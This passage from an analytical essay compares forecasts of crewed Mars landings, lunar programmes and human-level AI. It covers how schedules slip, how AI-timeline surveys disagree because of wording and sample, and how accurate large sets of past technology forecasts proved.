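| 2025 | Musk | People on Mars | 2031 "more likely" | 6 | Open |
| 2026 | Musk | People leave for Mars | 2031 to 2033 | 5 to 7 | Open |

The Space Task Group advised President Nixon on what to do after Apollo, and each of its three dates for Mars was tied to a different level of spending. Congress created the National Commission on Space, whose chairman, Thomas Paine, had run NASA in 1969 and sat on the Space Task Group. The first President Bush announced the Space Exploration Initiative in 1989, and in May 1990 he set a deadline for reaching Mars of 2019, the fiftieth anniversary of the first Moon landing. His son's Vision for Space Exploration set a date for a Moon landing but not for a later mission to Mars.

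Musk's dates for 2016 and 2025 come from mceglowski's chronology in *Musk on Mars*. Michigan Public (2022) reported the 2029 date, which Musk gave in a one-word reply on Twitter. The newest date comes from *Илон Маск назвал сроки высадки людей на Марсе* (Jin, 2026), a Russian news report from July.

If schedules were accurate, the horizon to a crewed Mars landing would shrink by one year every year. The stated horizon has shrunk from a century to about six years, but most of that fall came between 1954 and 1969, and the rest came when a company began naming dates alongside governments. Government horizons doubled between 1969 and 1990. Jin's headline describes Musk's estimate of five to seven years as half of NASA's, which would put NASA's expected landing 10 to 14 years away. The range in 1969 was 12 to 17 years, so the official horizon would have shrunk by only two or three years in 57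 years.

Musk's horizon has fallen faster, from nine years in 2016 to between five and seven in 2026. If that trend continued until the horizon reached zero, the landing would come in 2039 using the five-year figure, or 2061 using the seven-year figure. The result is too sensitive to that choice to be worth much as a forecast, but it shows how far his dates have been from converging.

### How Apollo kept its date

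On 25 May 1961 Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon "before this decade is out". Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on 20 July 1969, with five months to spare.

Apollo differed from later programmes most in its funding. NASA's budget grew more than fivefold between 1961 and 1965, and the Moon landing had priority. NASA's *Summary Report, Future Programs Task Group* (1965), written for President Johnson, told planners to apply available resources to the programmes already under way, "especially the Apollo program", before starting large new missions.

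The same report also made near-term forecasts that two-man Gemini crews would begin flying in 1965, the Saturn IB rocket would be in use by 1966 and the giant Saturn V by 1967. NASA met all three dates. The report also forecast three-man Apollo crews from 1967, but a fire killed the first crew on the launch pad that January, and no Apollo crew flew until October 1968. NASA still met its deadline for landing on the Moon because its administrator, James Webb, had persuaded the White House to promise a landing by the end of the decade, rather than in 1967 as NASA had been planning.

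Politics also helped. Johnson had championed the programme as vice-president and kept it going after Kennedy's murder, and Nixon took office only six months before the landing. The goal was also modest, since Apollo 11 had to keep two men on the surface for less than a day.

A space programme with a rival and a firm deadline can still fail. In August 1964 the Soviet leadership ordered its engineers to land a cosmonaut on the Moon by 1967 or 1968, but none ever landed. The Soviet programme had less money than the American one, its design bureaus competed with each other, and all four test launches of its Moon rocket failed.

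### Three causes of delay

Falling budgets ended NASA's plans for after Apollo. In a 1965 report, NASA expected to be able to launch six Saturn Vs a year by 1969, and it listed a space station, a lunar base with a roving vehicle and a planetary spacecraft among the missions it might start around 1970. But its share of federal spending fell from about 4.4% in 1966 to 1% in 1975. NASA stopped ordering Saturn Vs in 1968, launched 13 in all, and cancelled the last three planned Moon landings. The report also proposed sending a robot lander called Voyager to Mars in 1971, but Congress refused to fund it in 1967, and Voyager's smaller successor, Viking, landed in 1976. A crewed Mars landing in the 1980s would have cost far more than Voyager, and Nixon approved only the Space Shuttle.

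The Vision for Space Exploration is the best example of a change of administration disrupting a schedule. In 2004 President George W. Bush promised a return to the Moon by 2020. In 2010 President Obama proposed cancelling the programme and made an asteroid NASA's target instead, and in 2017 President Trump changed the target back to the Moon. NASA had spent about $9 billion on the cancelled programme, although its capsule, Orion, survived. Funding also contributed to the delay. A review committee had already reported in 2009 that NASA's expected budget would not fund a lunar lander until well into the 2030s, so the 2020 date was out of reach before Obama proposed the cancellation.

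Artemis, which grew out of Trump's decision, shows technical delay most clearly. In March 2019 the administration told NASA to land on the Moon by 2024, four years sooner than NASA had planned. In 2021 NASA hired SpaceX to build the lander, a version of Starship, for that date, which many people thought unrealistic, according to *NASA Shares Early Planning for Artemis III* (2026). No version of the lander can carry a crew yet, and the Moon suits are not ready either. Limited funding also contributed, since Congress at first paid for only one lander, and Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, had to wait until 2023 for a contract to build a second.

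Most of the delay comes from technology that nobody has tried. Repairs to a hydrogen leak during a fuelling rehearsal in February 2026, and to a helium fault that followed, delayed the next Artemis flight by about two months (Discover Magazine, *Major Changes to NASA’s Artemis III and Artemis IV Missions*, 2026). Refuelling the Starship lander in orbit is harder. The lander uses most of its propellant to reach Earth orbit, so tankers must fill a depot there with extremely cold liquid oxygen and methane, from which the lander must refuel. In 2024 SpaceX moved propellant between two tanks inside one ship, but it has never moved propellant from one ship to another.

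### Artemis in late 2026

Artemis II carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, the first people to go there since 1972. NASA had planned to land on the Moon with Artemis III, but on 27 February its administrator, Jared Isaacman, changed that flight to a rehearsal in Earth orbit and moved the landing to Artemis IV in 2028, the year NASA had been aiming for before the 2019 order.

In its October update, NASA (2026) describes a 14-day Artemis III flight in 2027. The crew will dock with a test version of Blue Origin's lander and then with a test version of SpaceX's. According to Geo News' *NASA Artemis III explained* (2026), they will enter Blue Origin's but not SpaceX's. The article also notes that outside experts doubt the planned 2028 Moon landing and that China aims to land by 2030.

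*When will NASA launch Artemis III* (Lada, 2026) compares the Artemis III rehearsal to Apollo 9, which tested the lunar lander in Earth orbit in March 1969, four months before the landing. Isaacman similarly argues that NASA reached the Moon in 1969 by going step by step and flying often. But Artemis has further to go than Apollo did at that stage. Apollo's lander was nearly finished by Apollo 9, and the programme flew five crews in the nine months up to the landing, while more than a year will separate Artemis II from Artemis III.

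How soon Starship can land depends partly on how many tanker flights it needs. On 22 October Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety panel, put the latest estimate at around 22. Musk called this far too high and said 6 to 8. NASA's programme manager, Jeremy Parsons, said the next day that the agency expected fewer than 22, but Isaacman described Musk's figure as Starship's "ultimate potential end state". Starship flew in May, July and September 2026, about once every two months. At that rate eight tanker flights would take 16 months and 22 would take nearly four years. Propellant would boil away in the meantime, so SpaceX must launch much more often on either estimate.

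Blue Origin's plan needs only four launches and no refuelling in orbit, and NASA says it will use whichever lander is ready first. This hedges against delay, although Blue Origin has not yet landed anything on the Moon. The safety panel intends to recommend that NASA revisit its plans for Artemis IV, according to 24tv.ua's *Илон Маск и NASA разошлись во мнениях*.

NASA wants to build a base on the Moon after the landing. Next Wave Wire's *NASA Alters Course in Moon Push* (2026) reports that in March the agency dropped its planned lunar-orbit station and put the effort into a surface base costing roughly $20 billion. NASA speaks of "an enduring human presence", which a base with rotating crews would satisfy. The National Commission on Space's *Pioneering the Space Frontier* counts only a permanent community as a settlement, and no government in the table gave a date for one.

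### SpaceX's dates for the Moon and Mars

In a September 2016 talk, Musk gave dates for settling Mars. He planned to land an uncrewed capsule called Red Dragon there in 2018, begin trips with a much larger ship in late 2022, and put a million people on the planet in 40 to 100 years (The Planetary Society, *A million people in 40 to 100 years*, 2016). He also promised that the Falcon Heavy rocket would first fly in early 2017. It flew a year late, in February 2018, and went on to launch satellites for paying customers. SpaceX abandoned Red Dragon in 2017 and has never sent a mission to land on Mars.

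Since then, the schedules have typically put an uncrewed landing at the next opportunity and a crewed one two or four years later. Opportunities come every 26 months, when Earth and Mars line up, so a delay of a few weeks can postpone a mission by two years. In March 2025 Musk wrote that Starship would leave for Mars at the end of 2026. The same year he also put the chance at "50/50", a much better forecast than the unqualified one. When the window opened in late October 2026, SpaceX had not done a refuelling test and had no ship ready. The next window opens in late 2028, according to *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* (2026), at about the time NASA will want Starship for the Moon.

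In January 2025 Musk called the Moon "a distraction", but in February 2026 he announced that SpaceX was now concentrating on building a "self-growing city" there. He thought this could be done in less than ten years, while a city on Mars would take 20 to 30 years (2046 to 2056). He still expected to start building on Mars in five to seven years.

The lunar dates are slipping too. Hi-News.ru's *Илон Маск отказался от Марса* (2026) reports that in February SpaceX was aiming for an uncrewed Moon landing in March 2027. *SpaceX готовит высадку на Луну уже в 2027 году* (2026) gives the target as of October as the end of 2027, so the date slipped about nine months in eight months. Thomas reports that SpaceX now hopes to try refuelling between ships in early 2027, which would leave only months between the first attempt and the working depot needed for an end-of-year landing.

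Observers disagree about whether SpaceX still intends to go to Mars. Mceglowski argues that it can't, because shareholders will not pay for a colony that earns nothing and because its merger with Musk's AI company, xAI, has added another vast expense. Musk used to say that SpaceX should stay private until it reached Mars because shareholders would not fund such a colony. Joseph Gonzalez, an aerospace professor who worked on Artemis, sees the Moon as a place to find faults a few days from home before risking a crew on the longer trip. Musk has a financial reason to persist, since LatestLY's *Inside Musk’s SpaceX IPO Prospectus* reports that part of his pay depends on at least a million people living on Mars. But even if nobody ever goes, he keeps control of the company and a fortune in its shares.

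## How far forecasters disagreed

Musk's 2026 estimate of the wait for a crewed Mars mission was about half of NASA's. Forecasts of human-level AI differ far more. Experts with similar training have predicted dates fifty years apart, and researchers have collected enough of these forecasts to study why they disagree.

### What a spread of dates can mean

Forecasters may name different years because each is choosing from a wide range of plausible years. They may also mean different things by "human-level AI", or they may be different kinds of people, with different information and different reasons for speaking publicly. A chart of their dates looks much the same in every case. To tell these causes apart, researchers can ask each person for probabilities, ask random halves of one group differently worded questions, or ask several groups the same question. They can rarely do this with published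 statements, because forecasters chose their own wording.

A wide spread limits how accurate a group can be. If the middle half of a group's forecasts runs from 2040 to 2090, the true date is at least 25 years from one end of that range, so at least a quarter of the group is wrong by 25 years or more. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, treat wide disagreement among AI researchers as a sign that many of them forecast badly, but add that the average of many poor guesses can still be fairly good. Averaging works only if the errors fall on both sides of the truth.

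Forecasters can agree closely and still all be wrong. In the mid-1970s, O'Neill estimated that the first space colony would take about 14 years, and NASA's summer study estimated 22. The two forecasts differed on the engineering, but both assumed funding that never came.

### Turning statements into dates

Armstrong and Sotala worked from 257 predictions about AI that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had gathered for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Only 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong went through these and reduced each to a single year by the following rules:

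- For a range of years, he took the midpoint.
- If the forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- For a survey, he took the median expert's answer.
- If the forecast was for something short of human-level AI, or beyond it, he left the date unchanged, since the collection had about as many of one as of the other.

Some statements still needed a judgement call. A 1990 forecast that AI would come "within thirty years" is coded as 2020 if the phrase sets a deadline, but as 2005, the midpoint, if it describes a range. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong released a copy of the collection without his dates and invited readers to fix their own rules first and then add their own dates. The collection also includes his own 2007 forecast of AI in 2207, which he classed as a non-expert's and said he no longer stood by.

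The research group AI Impacts later recoded the collection, as its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes. It removed survey results, duplicates, repeat forecasts by one person within ten years, and entries that were not about general AI, then added a few forecasts, for a total of 65. For each forecast, it recorded up to two years: the earliest in which the speaker's words implied that AI was more likely than not, and the latest in which they implied that it was less likely than not. The median was 2037 for the first and 2033 for the second, compared with 2030 for Armstrong's dates.

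The coding rules hardly affect the median, although they can move a single forecast by decades. AI Impacts gives the example of one person who says AI will arrive "in about 100 years" and another who says "within about 100 years". They probably mean much the same thing, but the midpoint rule can put their forecasts fifty years apart.

### Always twenty years away

Critics often complain that AI forecasters always predict human-level AI in about twenty years, which is near enough to make the work seem important but too distant for anyone to refute the forecast any time soon. Armstrong and Sotala found some support for this complaint. Of 62 expert forecasts, 21 (34%) named a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 forecasts (39%) by journalists, writers and other non-experts. The other forecasts varied widely, and seven, three of them by experts, named dates after 2100.

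The experts' forecast horizons were therefore similar to those of non-experts and of the 15 forecasts that had already failed, most of which dated from before the AI field's slump in the 1980s and 1990s. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there was no sign of expertise in predicting when AI would arrive. They argued that if people with the same training reach opposite conclusions, those conclusions do not come from the training.

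This reading is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. Armstrong and Sotala judged the similarity by eye, and they concede that similar horizons don't rule out a difference in accuracy. The failed forecasts are a poor comparison group because there are few of them, each had to come due by 2012, and they are also part of the expert and non-expert groups they resemble. Some of the clustering may also come from how the forecasts were coded, since "within forty years", when read as a range, becomes a forecast of twenty years.

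Armstrong and Sotala's theoretical case is stronger. Research on expert judgement finds that experts do well when they get quick feedback on repeated, predictable tasks. Someone who predicts when human-level AI will arrive gets no feedback for decades. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress that comes from steady work, which people can forecast fairly well, from progress that needs a new idea. Mathematicians seldom predict when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, even though that problem is more precisely defined than human-level AI. Forecasters who extrapolate computing power treat AI as steady work, often without arguing that it needs no new idea.

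AI Impacts also found that horizons had changed little over the years. Forecasts from before and after 2000 looked a similar number of years ahead, and the correlation between the year of a forecast and its horizon was only 0.13 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The expected date of AI thus moved about one year later with each year that passed. This is limited evidence of a long-term pattern, because most of the forecasts came from a single twenty-year period.

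All six forecasts from before 1980, however, had horizons shorter than the collection's median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time (½ to the sixth power). The founders therefore do seem to have been optimistic, at least those who published a date. Michie's 1972 survey had a median of 50 years, which suggests that colleagues who hadn't published a date did not share their optimism.

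### The Maes-Garreau law

In 2007, Kevin Kelly, an editor at the magazine *Wired*, suggested that people predict a technology will arrive near the end of their own lives. He called this the "Maes-Garreau law", after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. For AI, the supposed motive is hope that a superhuman machine might save the forecaster from dying.

The law is easy to test because it implies that older forecasters should give much shorter horizons. A 30-year-old who expects to live to 80 should put AI about fifty years away, and a 60-year-old with the same expectation about twenty. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between age and horizon, so age accounts for only about 0.03% of the variation.

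Armstrong and Sotala tested the law more directly, using 55 forecasts for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The two tests use much the same forecasts, so they aren't independent. The law may still hold for a few individuals, but it cannot explain why forecasters in general disagree.

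### Who makes the forecasts

Forecasts varied more with the forecaster's line of work than with age. AI Impacts sorted forecasters into researchers trying to build general intelligence (AGI researchers), other AI researchers, futurists, and everyone else. The table gives each group's median for the year by which a member's forecast implied that human-level AI was more likely than not to exist.

| Group | Forecasts before 2000 | Forecasts since 2000 | People in the later group |
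|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | None | 2033 | 13 |
| Other AI researchers | 1988 | 2051 | 16 |
| Futurists | 2031 | 2030 | 6 |
| Everyone else | 2036 | 2101 | 6 |

The 18-year gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers may arise because people who expect general AI soon are more likely to work on it, or because AGI researchers understand the problem better. The table is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and AI Impacts did not check whether the AGI researchers had made their forecasts earlier. The 1988 figure mostly reflects how early those seven AI researchers made their forecasts.

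The same gap affects surveys. In 2012 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom questioned four groups of experts. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that the median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040, and that the AGI groups gave the earliest answers. Only 29 of the 170 respondents were among the 100 most cited authors in AI, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). A different mix of groups would have produced a different median.

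People who volunteer a date in public also tend to name an earlier one than survey respondents do. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar people. Three surveys had medians 7, 11 and 23 years later than the statements, one had a median two years earlier, and three had medians within the statements' range. AI Impacts puts the overall difference at roughly a decade and suspects that people with startling views are keener to publicise them. The true gap may be larger, because people sometimes publicly give a later year than their own median; someone who agrees that there will be AI in 2060 may expect it in 2040.

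Muehlhauser found a further problem, which was that about 70% of the 65 forecasts came from three sources. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971. Another 18 came from a close-knit circle of futurists who formed in the 1990s around mailing lists such as Extropy Chat. The blogger Alexander Kruel collected 23 more in interviews in 2011 and 2012, with people as varied as the mathematician Timothy Gowers and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Only three of the 65 forecasts were made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolated computing power.

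The searchers may have found these people because both groups moved in the same circles. MIRI commissioned the search and also created LessWrong, the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. Yudkowsky, who helped found MIRI, was one of the 1990s futurists. Muehlhauser suggests that searchers from the machine-learning community might have found quite different forecasts.

People who share their arguments also share their errors, so a crowd of them carries less information than its size suggests. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ, then n forecasts are worth only this many independent ones:

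effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nobody has measured ρ for the 18 futurists. If it were 0.5, averaging their dates would be about as informative as averaging the dates of two independent forecasters. Even if it were 0.1, their average would be only as informative as that of fewer than seven independent forecasters.

More recently, researchers at companies and universities have disagreed. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The interviewees disagreed about timelines, and those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. Company researchers see their companies' models before outsiders do, but they also have money and reputations at stake.

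Groups can give different forecasts even when they answer the same question. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported median forecasts of when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Experts expected this by 2030, superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) by 2028 and the public by 2037.

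Short-term results have not yet shown who is right about the long term. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast 2025 developments about as well as people who expected it later.

### How the wording changes the answer

Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts has run larger surveys since 2016 using a stricter definition, which requires unaided machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A 2019 survey, published in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), asked about machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, and also included the 2016 wording for comparison.

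All of these surveys use the abbreviation "HLMI", for high-level or human-level machine intelligence, so they are easy to confuse. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, attaches the "most human professions" definition to results from AI Impacts' survey. The difference between Müller and Bostrom's 2040 and the 2061 that AI Impacts reported four years later must come partly from the definition and partly from the AGI enthusiasts in the earlier sample, but the published medians are not enough to separate the two effects.

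AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences to take its surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, of 352 researchers. The results of the fourth survey, from December 2024, came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main figures.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of all tasks | Years ahead | 50% chance of all occupations | Years ahead |
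|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 | 122 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

(Not everyone answered both questions. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 date for all tasks as 2059.)

Grace and colleagues calculated these dates by fitting a curve to each person's probabilities, averaging the curves, and taking the year when the average reached 50%. This can give a different date from the median of the individual answers. Suppose six out of ten researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 60%, and the other four put it at 10%. Those six have median dates before 2040, but the average probability for that year is only 40%, so the group's date is later. The averaged curve also combines each person's own doubt with disagreement between people, so its width doesn't measure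 either one alone.

The date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do all tasks barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between the last two surveys. It is less clear that researchers had reconsidered the steps leading there, since the dates for the 32 narrower tasks included in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and eleven moved later. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the original two gave similar answers, so the change of sample probably doesn't explain the shift.

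Individual respondents continued to disagree widely. The error band around the average was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people took part, which made the estimate of the average more precise but did not bring respondents' views closer together. Forecasts also differed by respondents' background. In 2016, respondents from Asia expected human-level AI in 30 years and those from North America in 74. In 2023, people who had taken their first degree in Asia expected it 11 years sooner than everyone else.

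The question format also has a large effect on forecasts. AI Impacts gives a random half of its respondents fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asks them for years. It gives the other half fixed numbers of years and asks for probabilities. In 2023 the group asked for years put a 50% chance on human-level AI within 17 years, while the group asked for probabilities put a 50% chance on it within 34. Because respondents were assigned at random, the format must have caused nearly all of the difference. AI Impacts averages the two results, since nobody knows which is more accurate.

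### Tasks and occupations

The gap between the forecast dates for automating all tasks and all occupations is stranger. It was 69 years in 2023, but the dates should be close, because machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. The survey defines an occupation as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people.

Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest several possibilities:

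- Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.
- The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking through particular jobs may make full automation seem further off.
- Respondents may picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".
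- They may answer when employers will adopt the machines, although the survey asks only when it will be feasible.

The survey's respondents also named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated. The largest group chose computing and mathematical jobs, ahead of science, healthcare and management. The respondents were computer scientists, so they may know better than others how hard that work is, but they may also have had trouble imagining a machine doing their own jobs.

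The gap has since shrunk to 56 years, mainly because both dates came closer. But the occupations horizon was 2.7 times as long as the tasks horizon in 2016 and 4.1 times as long in December 2024. This ratio is the fairer measure of the inconsistency, because RAND's panels had found that spread grows roughly in proportion to the horizon.

Someone quoting the surveys can make human-level AI sound close by citing 2042 or distant by citing 2098, although both dates come from the same researchers in the same month. Grace and colleagues accept that such effects count against the accuracy of their averages. The change since 2022 is still informative, because AI Impacts asked nearly the same questions each time and the dates given in answer to both moved much earlier.

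About 10% of the researchers invited to the latest survey replied, and Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies are also probably under-represented because those companies now publish less at the conferences. If company staff expect faster progress than academics, as Field and colleagues' interviews suggest, including more of them would have given an earlier date. The low response rate alone seems less of a worry, because Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version, that most groups of researchers replied to the 2023 survey at similar rates.

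Experts disagreed even when the question was precisely worded. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical questions with exact statements, so there is little room to argue about what counts as solving one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey in which one quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of these problems by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30%. This gap seems to reflect real uncertainty about what machines will be able to do.

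Researchers also disagree about whether AGI already exists. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 of them, defining AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% thought it already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 4% thought nobody could build it. These percentages are rough because the poll was small, but the respondents disagreed even though they had all been given the same definition and could try the same public models.

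### Uploading and space

Fewer people have forecast dates for mind uploading or space settlement, so comparisons are rougher. The table compares pairs of forecasts made at about the same time by the ratio between their horizons.

| Event | Shorter horizon | Longer horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI, two question formats, 2023 | 17 years | 34 years | 2 |
| Human-level AI, tasks and occupations, 2023 | 24 years | 93 years | 3.9 |
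| Simulated human brain, Markram (2009) and Sandberg (2014) | 10 years | 50 years | 5 |
| First space colony, O'Neill and the summer study, mid-1970s | 14 years | 22 years | 1.6 |
| People to Mars, Musk and NASA, 2026 | 5 to 7 years | 10 to 14 years | 2 |

Forecasts of uploading vary the most, and all the usual causes contribute. Markram and Sandberg were predicting different kinds of simulated brain, and only Markram was seeking money for his project. But the neuroscientists who answered the 2024 survey were all given the same definition and weren't promoting a project, and they still doubted their own dates.

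Space forecasts look more consistent because most of them are schedules that assume funding, so they differ mainly over how long construction would take. Forecasters disagreed more about whether anyone would pay, but a list of dates doesn't show this because sceptics seldom publish schedules. Von Braun's forecasts show how much the funding assumption matters. In 1954 he thought reaching Mars was at least a century away, but in 1969, with Apollo's budget behind him, he put it 13 years away.

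Forecasters in the same circle sometimes disagreed. Hanson and Yudkowsky took part in the same mailing list and had heard many of the same arguments, but disagreed about whether uploading or human-level AI was likely to come first.

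## Hit rates across large sets of forecasts

Few forecasts of human-level AI, mind uploading or space settlement have come due, so a hit rate for those alone would mean little. Several researchers have instead scored large sets of older forecasts about technology in general, and sometimes about population and the economy. Their results differ widely, partly because they count hits differently. Kurzweil's hit rate, for example, is 86% by his own count and 7% by a critic's.

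### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel rate the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, explains the method. Eight experts, working independently, gave each forecast a mark from 1 to 5:

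- 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true
- 2 for a good prediction that had come true
- 3 for something that had not happened yet but might
- 4 for a prediction that was just wrong
- 5 for one that made the judge wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking

Albright averaged the marks and counted a forecast as accurate if its average was 2 or lower. About 45 of the 100 passed. The rule is lenient in that a forecast could pass even if half the panel thought it had not happened, provided the other half gave it top marks.

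The four forecasts the panel rated best were about cheap high-capacity communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and the many applications of lasers. Two of the four it rated worst were about human hibernation, one for hours or days and the other for months or years. The other two were about using nuclear explosives for jobs such as mining, and an inexpensive missile defence. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, and that no other field, including aerospace, did better than 50%.

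Kahn and Wiener's main entry on space combined permanently crewed satellites and lunar installations with interplanetary travel. Only the satellites existed by 2000, so a strict grader would mark the entry wrong. Kahn and Wiener expected computers to assist with professional work such as translation and medical diagnosis, but put "true" artificial intelligence on a separate list of 25 less likely innovations.

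They were also very confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates behind the main list. They described the 25 less likely items as even bets, "give or take a factor of five", or probabilities between 17% and 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they gave each of the 100 more than an 83% chance, and concludes that they were hugely overconfident. A forecaster who gave every item 90% and got 45 right would have a Brier score of 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. By the same reading, they gave true AI at least a one in six chance by 2000.

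It is harder to tell whether 45% is a good result. As Muehlhauser points out, nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same list, so there is no record of which forecasts seemed obvious at the time. For example, companies were already buying computers, so the prediction that they would buy more was fairly safe.

### Military and official forecasts

Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, reported a much better result in 2018. They had experts assess forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. The average accuracy score was 0.76 out of 1. Because this is an average of scores, it isn't directly comparable to the share of forecasts that came true. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were much more accurate than forecasts about technology with physical effects. Military forecasters may have an advantage, because weapons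 take decades to develop and some of the equipment of 2020 was already being developed when the forecasts were made.

The broadest study is *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), by Mullins of the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology. Open Philanthropy chose 17 documents, mostly from governments, the United Nations and research institutes. Sixteen of them yielded 761 usable forecasts, all made at least ten years ahead, and the other contained no forecasts of its own. Mullins's team determined the outcomes of 435 forecasts and left out the rest, partly for lack of time.

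Mullins counted a forecast as correct if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon before or after the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was correct if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. A forecast could therefore fail because the event happened too early. RAND's 1964 report included a forecast that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984. The bazooka dates from 1942, so Mullins recorded an error of 42 years. A grader who checked only whether the weapon existed by 1984 would have counted the forecast as correct.

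Under Mullins's rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35%) succeeded. The table gives the success rates for the five methods with more than ten forecasts each.

| Method | Successes | Rate | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a measured trend | 38 of 80 | 48% | 3 |
| Extending a trend without figures | 15 of 37 | 41% | 1 |
| Computer or economic models | 41 of 109 | 38% | 5 |
| Scenarios | 40 of 133 | 30% | 4 |
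| Asking experts | 10 of 61 | 16% | 1 |

Mullins calculated that an uninformed guess would succeed 21% of the time and concluded that every method does better than that. This doesn't follow for expert opinion, because the test could show only that a method was worse than guessing, so passing it is not evidence that the method is better. However, the experts in the table are essentially RAND's panels, so the 16% may reflect that study's ambiguous questions more than expert forecasting in general. The second row also rests on a single document, NASA's 1976 forecast of space technology. With so few documents, it is difficult to separate the effect of the method from that of the people who used it.

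Mullins also found that forecasts for more distant dates succeeded about as often as nearer ones. This is surprising, since the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' political and economic forecasts were little better than chance after five years. The 30% rule may explain the result. It allows a ten-year forecast an error of three years either way and a thirty-year forecast nine, so distant forecasts are easier to get right by luck. In Mullins's own model of guessing, where an event is equally likely to fall in any of 59 years, the thirty-year forecast is about three times as likely to succeed.

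| Horizon | Successes | Rate | Chance of success by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 16 of 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11 to 20 years | 42 of 128 | 33% | 13% to 22% |
| More than 20 years | 94 of 260 | 36% | 23% to 38% |

Ten-year forecasts succeeded almost three times as often as guesses, while forecasts for more than twenty years ahead may have done little better than guesses. The model of guessing is crude, but the comparison suggests that accuracy declined as the time horizon lengthened.

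Mullins also concludes that long-range forecasts are as likely to give a date that is too late as one that is too early. This conclusion has a similar problem, because the calculation includes only events that have happened; the others have no date to compare with the forecast. Only 19 of the 61 expert forecasts could be included, and on average those events came six years sooner than the experts expected. The average leaves out events like a permanent lunar base, which still has not been built decades after its forecast date.

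### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil has published so many predictions with dates that people have graded his more often than anyone else's. By his own count, 115 of 147 were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning a year or two late, for a combined 86%.

Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, had volunteers grade 172 predictions for 2009 from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They used five grades from "true" to "false", with "cannot decide" in the middle. Of the grades given by nine volunteers, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". For a second group, recruited through a website for volunteers, the figures were 30% and 57%.

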